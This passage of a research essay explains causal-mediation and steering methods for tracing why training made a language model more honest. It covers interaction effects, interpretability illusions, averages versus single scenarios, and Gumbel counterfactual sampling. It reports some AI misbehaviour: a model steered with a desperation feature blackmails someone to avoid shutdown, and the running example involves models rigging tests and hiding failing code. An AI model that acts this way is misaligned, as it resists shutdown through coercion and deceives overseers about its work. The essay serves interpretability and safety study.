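If honesty requires both calm and caution, blocking either one removes the whole effect, so each appears to carry 100% of it and the shares add up to 200%. If either is enough, blocking only one changes nothing, so each appears to carry 0%, even though together they carry the whole effect.

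Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace the problem to the way a transformer combines its parts. A component adds its output, h, to the residual stream, which also contains r, the information that goes around the component. Later layers compute the outcome from the sum, so write the outcome as Ψ(r + h). If 0 marks a value without the treatment and 1 a value with it, then

effect of giving = Ψ(r₀ + h₁) − Ψ(r₀ + h₀)

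effect of taking away = Ψ(r₁ + h₁) − Ψ(r₁ + h₀)

Both edits change h by the same amount, but against different backgrounds. The interaction is the effect of taking away minus the effect of giving. It is +25 points when honesty needs both calm and caution, and −25 points when either is enough. (Pearl's natural indirect effect is the effect of giving. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a different convention and use that name for the effect of taking away.)

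The interaction comes from curvature in Ψ. For example, suppose Ψ(z) = z², where z = r + h, and the treatment raises both r and h from 0 to 1. Raising h while r stays at 0 increases the outcome from 0 to 1. Returning h to 0 while r stays at 1 reduces the outcome from 4 to 1. The effects of h are therefore 1 and 3, and the interaction is the difference, 2. If Ψ were a straight line, the two effects would be equal. In general, the interaction equals the change in h times the change in r times the average curvature between the two conditions, so it is small when the conditions barely differ. The same algebra applies to a coordinate swap, because an activation is the sum of its component along the calm direction and the remainder.

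Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". The outcome was the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The baseline was a similar sentence with no repeated name.

Earlier researchers had identified one attention head as passing the right name to the output. Giving its normal value to the baseline run had an effect of 2.58, the largest of all 144 heads. Taking that value away from the normal run had an effect of only 0.29, which ranked 12th. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Giving their normal values to the baseline run did almost nothing, because their signal matters only when other heads are active too. When those values were taken away from the normal run, all nine ranked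 among the 26 most important heads. A researcher who ran the edits in either direction alone would therefore have overlooked part of the mechanism.

How much the two rankings disagree depends on the prompts. The rankings correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but at 0.509 on the names task and at 0.15 on the same task in the larger GPT-2 medium. Vig and colleagues could assume no interaction when they studied attention heads because they had changed only a single pronoun.

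Groups of heads also interact. Earlier researchers had identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. Replacing their values with baseline ones lowered the score by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the values of the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's values had already been replaced, because those heads then push towards the wrong name.

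Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. A large interaction is a sign that a ranking of single edits depends on the prompts and may miss backups, but it doesn't identify the other component involved. One backup head had almost no interaction overall (−0.07), yet its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main name-passing heads were removed. Finding such partners requires joint edits, and ten candidate directions already allow 1,024 combinations. The developer can't run them all for every scenario, but she can test the pairs she has reason to suspect, such as calm and caution.

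Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, offer a way to show the importance of a component that has backups. They start from a philosopher's example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have if she hadn't thrown. Holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit shows that her throw mattered. In a model, this means editing one component while keeping later ones at the values they had before the edit, so that they can't compensate. GPT-2's backup heads looked more important than its main heads without this step (0.74 against 0.14), but less important with it (0.60 against 1.16).

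Because researchers rarely know which components to hold fixed, the method averages over many choices. It also edits whole sets of components, starting with large sets and shrinking them as it identifies which ones matter. Across five tasks and three models, removing the heads it ranked highest hurt the task at least as much as removing those ranked highest by exact one-at-a-time edits, and the damage was at least as specific to the task.

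The developer should hold the backups fixed if she wants to know what calm contributes when nothing can compensate, and let them respond if she wants to know what will happen when someone removes calm from the finished model.

### When training changes what a direction does

The algebra above assumes that later layers work the same way in both conditions, which is true when the treatment is a prompt. But the developer's training changes those layers too. Suppose calm stays at 2 units in both models, but each unit adds 5 points of honesty in the old model and 15 in the new one. Honesty then rises by 2 × 15 − 2 × 5 = 20 points. Swapping the calm values between the models has no effect on honesty, because it replaces 2 with 2.

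This is right by Pearl's definition, because training didn't work by changing the level of calm, so all 20 points are a direct effect. But the improvement still depends on calm, because training changed how the model responds to it. Ablating calm would lower the score by 10 points in the old model and by 30 in the new one.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, show how much training can change a vector's effect. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping human friends. After this training alone, the model showed neither of Ducky's habits. When Hahm and colleagues then trained it only to explain science like a rubber duck, it also began urging users to give up their friendships. The same training had no such effect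 on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

In the next experiment, steering replaced the second round of training. When the rubber-duck vector was added to the model trained on the documents, up to 70% of replies discouraged friendship. The equivalent maximums for the other two characters were 60% and 90%. In the original model, a vector built from the same replies never produced the second habit at any layer or strength tested.

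Each condition had only ten questions with one answer each, so 70% means seven replies. The figures are the highest from a search over 32 layers and several strengths, so they overstate the typical effect. However, a similar search in the original model found nothing, so selection alone can't explain the contrast. Prompts gave stronger evidence, because instructions to adopt the first habit brought out the second in 45% to 56% of 300 replies per character after the document training, and in no replies without that training.

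Overlap between the two habits' vectors does not seem to fully explain the link between the habits. Hahm and colleagues removed the friendship direction from the rubber-duck vector, and did the same for the other characters, but the second habit still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of replies. The link probably lies in how later layers respond to the vector, though Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

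The developer can check for this kind of change by adding the same small amount of calm to the old and new models and comparing how much honesty rises per unit of calm. If the slopes differ, a single "share mediated by calm" hides the difference, so she should report both slopes and the result of the swap in each direction.

### Vectors that contain something else

Suppose a direction labelled "calm" has components of 0.8 along calm and 0.6 along politeness, and the two are perpendicular. Steering by 10 units then adds 8 units of calm and 6 of politeness, so any change in behaviour could come from either.

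*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tests how much this matters by steering four models during two gambling games, one with cards and one with balloons. Some steering vectors came from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible", which encourages large numbers as well as risk. Others came from each model's own risky and cautious choices.

The researchers built twelve "shortcut" directions for the content they suspected, including quantities, task wording and answer format, and subtracted them from each steering vector. Pooled over the cases that had a clear effect before the subtraction, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (18 to 47%), and the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% (69 to 80%). Most of the loss for the instruction vectors came from removing the quantity directions. The remaining effect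 was never clearly stronger than that of random directions, even at eight times the usual strength.

The instructions seem to have worked largely by making the models pick bigger numbers. But picking more cards is also how a player takes more risk in this game, so the subtraction may also have removed some of the intended content. A shortcut missing from the list would cause the opposite error, making too much of the effect look genuine.

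However, the vectors from the models' own choices kept only 7% of their effect (3 to 13%) when they were used on the other game. A vector can therefore still have an effect after every listed shortcut is removed, yet represent something much narrower than willingness to take risks. The developer should subtract directions for politeness, reply length and hesitant wording from her calm vector, then test what is left on scenarios of a different kind.

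### Oversized pushes and general damage

If calm readings lie between 1 and 5, steering that sets calm to 12 shows how the model behaves in a state it never enters in ordinary runs. A large push can also damage the model, so the developer might see fewer shortcuts only because the model no longer writes code well enough to rig a test.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured this trade-off for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models. He measured each push relative to the typical length of an activation. He then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit, fixed that choice, and repeated the measurements on new questions. A setting passed only if it still changed the behaviour and still stayed within the limit:

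| Permitted loss in accuracy | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 37.5% |
| 3 percentage points | 72.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 76.8% |

The changes in behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the original and new questions. An edit could fail the strictest limit without doing real damage, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% interval to stay within the limit. With about 1,500 questions, the margin of error would be about one point for an edit that changed whether 5% of answers were correct, equally in both directions.

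Some settings that met the limit on the protected benchmarks still harmed abilities outside them. Raj's vectors changed behaviour much more than control vectors that disturbed unrelated outputs equally. An effect can therefore be specific to a vector even if the vector also disturbs unrelated outputs.

Ablation can do the same kind of damage. In the risk-taking study, removing the twelve shortcut directions from the model's own activations, rather than from the steering vector, eliminated the effect of steering on questionnaire answers. Removing twelve random directions left the effect intact, which suggests that the result is specific to the shortcut directions. But removing the shortcut directions also shifted the answers without steering, perhaps because the model needs some of them to produce numbers at all. The developer should check that, with each edit applied, the model still solves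 tasks that don't involve honesty, such as ordinary coding problems.

### Ordinary values in an artificial combination

A swap avoids oversized values because the new value comes from a real run, but it can still create a combination of values that no input would produce. For example, if calm and caution always rise together in ordinary runs, swapping in only a high calm value produces high calm with low caution.

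*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks (2025)* compares natural activations with ones edited by three common methods, including shifting activations along the difference between two averages. The edited activations differed from natural ones more than separate samples of natural activations differed from each other. This happened even when the edits produced the intended behaviour, so getting that behaviour doesn't show that the edited activations were realistic.

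The best-known warning about such states is Makelov, Lange and Nanda's *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Swapping the value along a direction changes behaviour only if that value differs between the two conditions and changing it affects the output. A direction can meet both requirements by combining two unrelated components. One differs between the conditions but has no effect on later layers, and the other could change the output but has the same value in both conditions.

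Suppose an activation has two entries, and later layers respond only to the second. The activation is (0, 0) in the old model and (2, 0) in the new one, so its shift doesn't explain the change in behaviour. An intervention then replaces the old model's projection onto the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with the new model's. The projection is 0 in the old model and 1.41 in the new one, so the edit adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to the old activation. The second entry becomes 1, a value it had in neither model, and the behaviour changes.

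Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2, in a layer that contributed very little to the names task. They searched for whichever direction had the desired effect when swapped. The search was inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, where many directions have no effect on the output. They argued that the residual stream is less prone to the problem, and in the same task they also found a direction that passed further checks.

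In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on later layers and checks whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to Makelov and colleagues' own toy network. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. If the input is 1 and the third unit's value is replaced with its value for an input of 5, the output is 5, as it should be. After removing the part of the third unit's direction that has no effect on the output, the same intervention gives only 1.8, so the direction fails the test even though both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal.

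Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping the directions found in MLP layers changed the answer as predicted at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solved 91.6% of the original sentences. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swap moved the difference between the two names' scores, which can change a lot without changing the answer.

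Their reply shows that the test can wrongly reject a direction, but it does not resolve the original worry. In the same toy network, a swap along a mixture of the first two units also gives an output of exactly 5, but it does so by setting the second unit to 2, a unit that is always 0 in ordinary use. Judged by the output alone, this swap looks as good as one along the third unit.

Comparing an intervention's result with the result of swapping the whole activation sometimes reveals a wrong answer. In the two-entry example, the full swap has no effect, which shows that the effect of the diagonal direction is misleading. In the three-unit network, the full swap also gives 5, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Checking for unnatural states isn't decisive either. Changing only the third unit produces (1, 0, 5), which is unnatural because the first and third units are always equal in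 ordinary use.

The developer is less at risk of this problem than these studies were, because she gets her calm direction from separate texts rather than by searching for whatever changes honesty, and because she edits the residual stream. If she tunes the direction to increase its effect on honesty, she will need evidence beyond the swap, such as which later components respond to calm in ordinary runs.

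### Large shifts with little influence

A developer who doesn't know where to look for the cause of a behaviour change might start with the activations that training shifted most. Researchers at OpenAI used to do this, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) compared it with an alternative in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and used a sparse autoencoder to divide its activations into features.

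They made one list of the 100 features whose activation differed most between this model and an aligned one. For the other list, they collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to the misaligned answer. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is

attribution = −(slope of the loss along d) × (activation along d − its average)

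The loss is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. Attribution is therefore high when a feature is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. The analysis computes attribution for both answers in each pair and takes the difference.

For example, a feature that is 5 units above its average and contributes 0.1 per unit scores 0.5, while a feature that is 1 unit above its average and contributes 2 per unit scores 2. The second feature scores four times as high even though it moved less.

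Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with each feature. The attribution list contained more features that could raise or lower misalignment than the other list did, and their average effect was larger. A second study, with 148 pairs of answers, gave the same result for a model that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The top feature by attribution was the same in both studies and was associated with provocative, extreme language. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than steering with any other feature on either list.

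Both lists can include features that are not mediators. Activation difference measures how much training changed a feature, regardless of whether the feature influences the answer. Attribution compares two answers from one model, so it can select a feature that training never changed. To combine the two, the developer could replace the average in the attribution formula with the old model's activation on the same text. This would quickly estimate the effect of the coordinate swap for every feature at once. The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant throughout the change, which is false when the effect levels off, so she should run real swaps on the highest-scoring features.

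Features that look alike can also differ in influence. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both respond to the word "green" and are both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feeds into later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the model was asked for green's code, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

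They tested whether such downstream connections help to predict a feature's influence. In each of ten groups of three to five similar features, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features, trying to put that one first. A score of 0 means it always succeeded, and guessing gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given examples of text that activates each feature, and adding the downstream connections improved this to 0.381. The gain is modest, comes from ten groups, and leaves most of the problem unsolved.

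The most relevant case for the developer involves several features related to desperation. In a test where an assistant about to be shut down could blackmail someone, steering with one of these features made Claude Haiku 4.5 do so, while steering with the others did not. The effective feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, and the others connected to features about discussing it. A "calm" direction built from stories could have the same weakness as the ineffective features, rising whenever the model describes calm people but having little influence on what the model does when its own tests fail.

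## Can an average result explain what happened in one scenario?

Suppose the developer's swaps show that returning calm to its old value lowers the new model's honesty from 85% to 78%. A colleague shows her a transcript in which the new model admitted that its code still failed, and asks whether it was honest because training had made it calmer. The 7-point drop is an average over 200 scenarios with many runs each, but the colleague is asking about one run of one scenario.

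### Multiplying two averages

A study without swaps might instead show that training raises calm on average, and that steering towards calm raises honesty on average. Glynn (2012), in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, warned that multiplying the two averages to estimate the indirect effect can hide a real effect or give it the wrong sign, even when the estimate of each path is unbiased.

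Let a be the number of units by which training raises calm in a given scenario, and b the points of honesty that one more unit of calm adds in that scenario. The scenario's own indirect effect is ab. Here are three invented test sets, each half deadline scenarios and half sales scenarios:

| | Deadline scenarios | Sales scenarios | Product of the averages | Indirect effect in every scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
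| Set A | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Set B | a = 1, b = 1 | a = −1, b = −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set C | a = 3, b = −1 | a = −1, b = 3 | 1 | −3 |

In Set A, training raises calm only in the deadline scenarios, where calm makes no difference to honesty. Training therefore doesn't change honesty through calm in any scenario, yet the average shift in calm and the average effect of steering are both 1, and so is their product. In Set B, training raises calm where calm increases honesty and lowers it where calm reduces honesty. Every scenario gains a point of honesty through calm, but a study that looked only at averages would find no shift in calm and no effect of steering. In Set C, the product of the averages has the wrong sign.

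The missing piece is the covariance between the two paths:

average of ab = (average a × average b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is −1 in Set A, 1 in Set B and −4 in Set C. Randomising the treatment and the mediator in separate experiments doesn't reveal it, because each experiment measures only its own average. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, likewise warn that randomising both is not enough to identify a mechanism.

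The paired regression doesn't help here either. If training affects honesty only through calm, the slope is zero in all three sets, so the estimated indirect effect is also zero, which is correct only for Set A.

A coordinate swap moves calm by each scenario's own shift, so it measures ab directly and avoids the problem. Goel and colleagues instead imposed the crisis protocol's average shift on every message. If the effect of the shift is linear, their experiment gives the product of the averages and leaves out the covariance.

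Glynn suggests stratification, which here means estimating the effect separately for each kind of scenario. This would give the right answer in all three sets, since the paths are constant within each kind, but only if the developer knows which kinds to separate. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* raises the same objection for patients, noting that researchers often don't know which characteristics should define the subgroups.

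### From groups to individuals

A correct average doesn't show how the effect is distributed across scenarios. An average of 7 points could come from 7 points in every scenario, or from 35 points in a fifth of them and none in the rest. The psychiatry paper distinguishes what is true on average from what is true of most individuals. People with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 people individually, the link between mood and cortisol varied greatly from person to person.

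In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) use typing as an example of a relation across a group that reverses within each person. Faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster.

They then looked for such differences in six datasets with repeated measurements of mood or heart activity. For each pair of variables, they computed a correlation over time for each person and a correlation across people for each occasion. In the first dataset, 78 people rated themselves about 130 times each. The average correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure was 0.75 across people, but only 0.47 within a person. The two averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons.

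The standard deviations of the individual correlations were also 2.09 to 4 times those of the group correlations, although the abstract describes this as a difference in variance. I put less weight on these ratios than Fisher and colleagues do, because their group correlations all come from the same people on different occasions and so should be similar. The spread among individuals is more informative by itself. For mood and loss of pleasure it was 0.23, whereas sampling error with 130 independent ratings would produce only about 0.07, so most of the variation is probably real. For fear and avoidance, *Person, Population, Mechanism* reports that the correlation was positive in every group but negative in a few individuals, who seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid.

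Fisher and colleagues explain that group results carry over to an individual when the process is ergodic, meaning that its statistics across individuals match its statistics within one individual over time. This requires the process to be the same in everyone and its mean and variance to stay steady. The developer's model easily meets the second requirement, because its weights are fixed and each run starts from an empty context. It may not meet the first, because the process could differ between scenarios. For example, calm may affect honesty differently when the pressure comes from a clock than when it comes from a manager.

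Neuroscientists have the same problem. According to *Group-to-Individual Generalizability and Individual-Level Inferences in Cognitive Neuroscience*, theories about how a brain produces behaviour concern processes within one person, while much of the evidence consists of averages and comparisons between people. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*, Speelman and McGann (2020) ask researchers to examine how many individuals show an effect. The developer could likewise report the share of scenarios in which the swap lowers honesty, alongside the average of 7 points.

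### How much do scenarios really differ?

Counting scenarios is harder than it sounds, because random variation between runs makes scenarios look different even when they aren't.

Steering probably does have different effects in different scenarios. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reviews earlier findings that steering often works on average but does nothing, or the opposite of what was intended, on some samples. Braun also studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each pair of training examples gives its own difference in activations, and steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions. The developer could check this for her calm and frantic texts before steering. It would help her predict whether steering along the "calm" direction will be reliable, but not which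 scenarios will respond badly.

In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026) steered a small cybersecurity model along emotion directions while it worked on 40 challenges, divided into 171 subtasks. Steering away from "grief-stricken" lowered the score by an average of 2.1 percentage points (−4.7 to 0.5) over ten random seeds. With this steering, the model completed fewer subtasks on seventeen challenges but more on eight.

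The results don't establish that the intervention helps on some challenges and hurts on others. Of the 25 challenges that changed, eight improved and 17 got worse. If the intervention had no effect and each of the 25 were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The eight gains could also be noise around a small loss on every challenge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the comparison descriptive, which seems right. When they tested for effects within categories of challenge, such as cryptography, none of the 98 results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

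Another of their results shows how much repeated runs can differ. Three full runs with the same direction, "desperate", together solved 12.5 points more than a single unsteered run, while one run each with "calm", "serene" and "desperate" together solved 10.8 points more. Repeating the same condition added at least as many new subtasks as changing the direction did, so two conditions that solve different subtasks may differ only by chance.

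Early results from a single seed need particular caution. Steering towards "calm" raised the score by 6.4 points with one seed, 2.9 with three, 1.4 with five and 2.1 with ten, and the ten-seed 95% interval includes zero. The 6.4-point gain came from a screen of 29 conditions. The unsteered model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds. If steered runs vary as much, the best of 29 single runs would typically score about 5 points above average even if no intervention worked.

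The developer can separate real differences from noise by subtracting variances. Suppose the rise in honesty has a mean of 25 points and a standard deviation of 20 points across her scenarios. With 20 runs per condition, noise alone contributes about 14 points, so

SD of the real effects ≈ √(20² − 14²) ≈ 14 points

If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, training appears to reduce honesty in 11% of scenarios but really does so in about 4%. About half of the measured variance reflects real differences between scenarios, so the best estimate for a scenario with a measured change of −5 points is +10, halfway between −5 and the mean of 25. Training probably increased honesty in that scenario.

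She can't make this correction with only one run per condition. Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questionnaires as 100 personas based on real survey participants. In one condition the model first wrote about a time it felt grateful, and in others Fan instead added a gratitude direction to the activations. At a strength of about 2.7, steering raised the average gratitude score as much as writing did.

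The average result doesn't show that steering affected each persona as writing did. At the lowest steering strength, personas' scores correlated with their scores after writing at 0.32 for gratitude and 0.63 in a parallel experiment on lack of control. Fan declines to treat these correlations as evidence of fidelity to individuals. One good reason is that a generally grateful persona will score high in both conditions, whatever steering does. On a related measure, personas' scores after writing about the target emotion correlated at 0.50 to 0.60 with their scores after writing about something neutral or opposite. A better test would correlate each persona's change under steering with its change after writing.

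The average also describes individual personas only loosely in Fan's data. Writing about gratitude raised a measure of feeling uplifted by an average of 0.58 points on a seven-point scale. The effect size implies that the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.88 across personas, so if they were normally distributed, about a quarter of the personas would have scored lower instead. Each persona gave only one scored answer per condition, so we can't tell how many of those decreases were real and how many were chance.

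### What can be said of one run?

The colleague is asking whether the new model would have been honest in this run if calm had stayed at its old value. The probability of necessity is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a given cause, among cases where both occurred. We can't observe it directly, but experiments can set limits on it.

Suppose an urgent message, added to randomly chosen runs, raises the rate of shortcuts from 20% to 60%. Out of 100 runs with the message, 60 end in a shortcut. Without the message, only 20 would have done so. Even if all 20 are among the 60, the other 40 would not have happened without it:

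probability of necessity ≥ (60 − 20) / 60 = 2/3

If the message never prevents a shortcut, the answer is exactly two thirds. If it causes some shortcuts and prevents others, the answer is higher. It could be as high as 100%, because the 20 runs that would end in a shortcut without the message might all be among the 40 that don't end in one with it.

The figure "at least two thirds" describes a pool of runs. Suppose the message raises the shortcut rate from 0% to 80% in half the scenarios and leaves it at 40% in the other half. The overall rates are still 20% and 60%. In the responsive scenarios, every shortcut depended on the message. In the others, there is no evidence that any did. Using the pooled figure to explain a particular shortcut therefore ignores the most important fact about it, which is the scenario it came from.

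Honesty rose from 60% to 85% with the developer's training. In every 100 runs, the new model is honest in 85, and at least 25 of those (29%) would have been dishonest with the old model. At most 40 of them (47%) would have been, because the old model is dishonest in only 40 runs out of 100. The probability of necessity is therefore between 29% and 47%, so most of the new model's honest runs would have been honest with the old model too.

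The same calculation works for calm. Returning calm to its old value lowers the new model's honesty from 85% to 78%, so between 7 and 22 of every 85 honest runs (8% to 26%) would not have been honest without the rise in calm. If the colleague had picked an honest transcript at random, the developer should say it would probably have been honest without the extra calm. This is compatible with a real average indirect effect of 7 points.

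### Running the same scenario again

The developer can test the scenario from the transcript directly instead of relying on the pooled figure. Unlike a doctor, who can't rerun a patient's case, she can run the new model on the scenario 200 times with calm at its new value and 200 times with calm at its old value.

Suppose the model is honest in 80% of runs with the new calm and 30% with the old. The scenario's own indirect effect is then 50 points, with a standard error of about 4, and estimating it doesn't require assuming that other scenarios are similar. The answer to the colleague's question also changes. In this scenario, honesty depended on the extra calm in 50 to 70 of every 80 honest runs (63% to 88%), so it probably did in this run.

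The edit still has to change only what it is meant to change, and it can do that in one scenario but not in another. Estimating the effect in each scenario also takes many runs. With only 20 runs per setting, the standard error would be about 14 points, while 200 runs per setting in all 200 scenarios would take 80,000 runs. She could choose a few scenarios beforehand and study those closely. If she chooses them because their effects looked large in the main experiment, she should estimate the effects again from new runs.

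She also has to choose where each rerun starts. Starting from the prompt measures calm's full effect in the scenario, including its effect on how the model approaches the task. Starting from the transcript just before the admission keeps the model's earlier work unchanged and measures only calm's effect from then on. The later start is closer to the colleague's question about this run, but it misses any effect calm had already had on the earlier text.

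If the model always chooses its most probable next token, the same prompt should give the same reply every time, so one edited rerun shows what would have happened in the original run. But most uses of language models involve random sampling, so what would have happened in a particular run remains uncertain even when the developer knows the scenario's rates exactly.

### Holding the sampling noise fixed

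One way to reduce this uncertainty is to reuse the run's random numbers. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the sampler can choose a token by adding an independent random number to each score and taking the highest total. If the random numbers come from the standard Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use this to ask how a particular text would have read if the model had been different when it wrote it. They keep the noise and change the model. Here is an invented example in which the model chooses between two words:

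| Next word | Noise | Score with new calm | Total | Score with old calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "report" | 0.3 | 1.5 | **1.8** | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| "delete" | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | **1.7** |

With the new calm, the model chose "report". With the old calm and the same luck, it would have chosen "delete".

If nobody saved the noise, the developer can reconstruct plausible values from the finished text. At each position, the method first draws a total for the token the model chose. It then draws totals for all the other tokens, allowing only values below that total, and subtracts the model's scores from the totals to recover the noise. Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of possible alternatives.

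Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to a version of GPT2-XL they had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model put the museum in Paris. With the noise held fixed, 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one original sentence, a visitor to Paris notices an eerie black circle, but in the new version the visitor is in Rome and finds a ruined silver sculpture.

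Such differences limit the method's use for long replies. Each random number is tied to a position in the text, so after the two versions diverge, the same number may affect how the model names a variable in one and whether it deletes a test in the other. The comparison is much easier to interpret for a one-word answer or the first token of a decision.

There is also a more basic assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two descriptions of a sampler can agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular run. Suppose the urgent message changes the probabilities of three actions like this:

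| Action | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Take a shortcut | 20% | 60% |
| Ask for help | 0% | 40% |
| Report the failure | 80% | 0% |

A simple sampler draws one number between 0 and 1 and goes down the list, adding up probabilities until the total passes that number. With the list in this order, the model takes a shortcut on draws from 0 to 0.2 without the message and from 0 to 0.6 with it. A third of the shortcuts taken with the message would therefore have happened anyway. If "ask for help" is moved to the top of the list, the model still takes a shortcut on draws from 0 to 0.2 without the message, but on draws from 0.4 to 1 with it. In that case, none of the shortcuts taken with the message would have happened without it.

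Both lists give the same 20% and 60%, so ordinary reruns can't show which answer is right, however many are done. The two answers, two thirds and 100%, are the lowest and highest values consistent with the experiment. Fixing the noise gives a single answer within that range, but which one depends on the sampler.

Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel version by its simplicity and its long use in research on human choice, where Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that people compare options whose appeal varies randomly. If each option gets its own independent noise, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. The Gumbel version is a reasonable convention. The developer can also look up how her own software draws tokens and get an answer that is correct for that software. But that answer may depend on the order in which a programmer listed the vocabulary, which is irrelevant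 to whether calm makes a model honest. If she reports what would have happened in one run, she should name the sampling method and also give the range from the probability of necessity.
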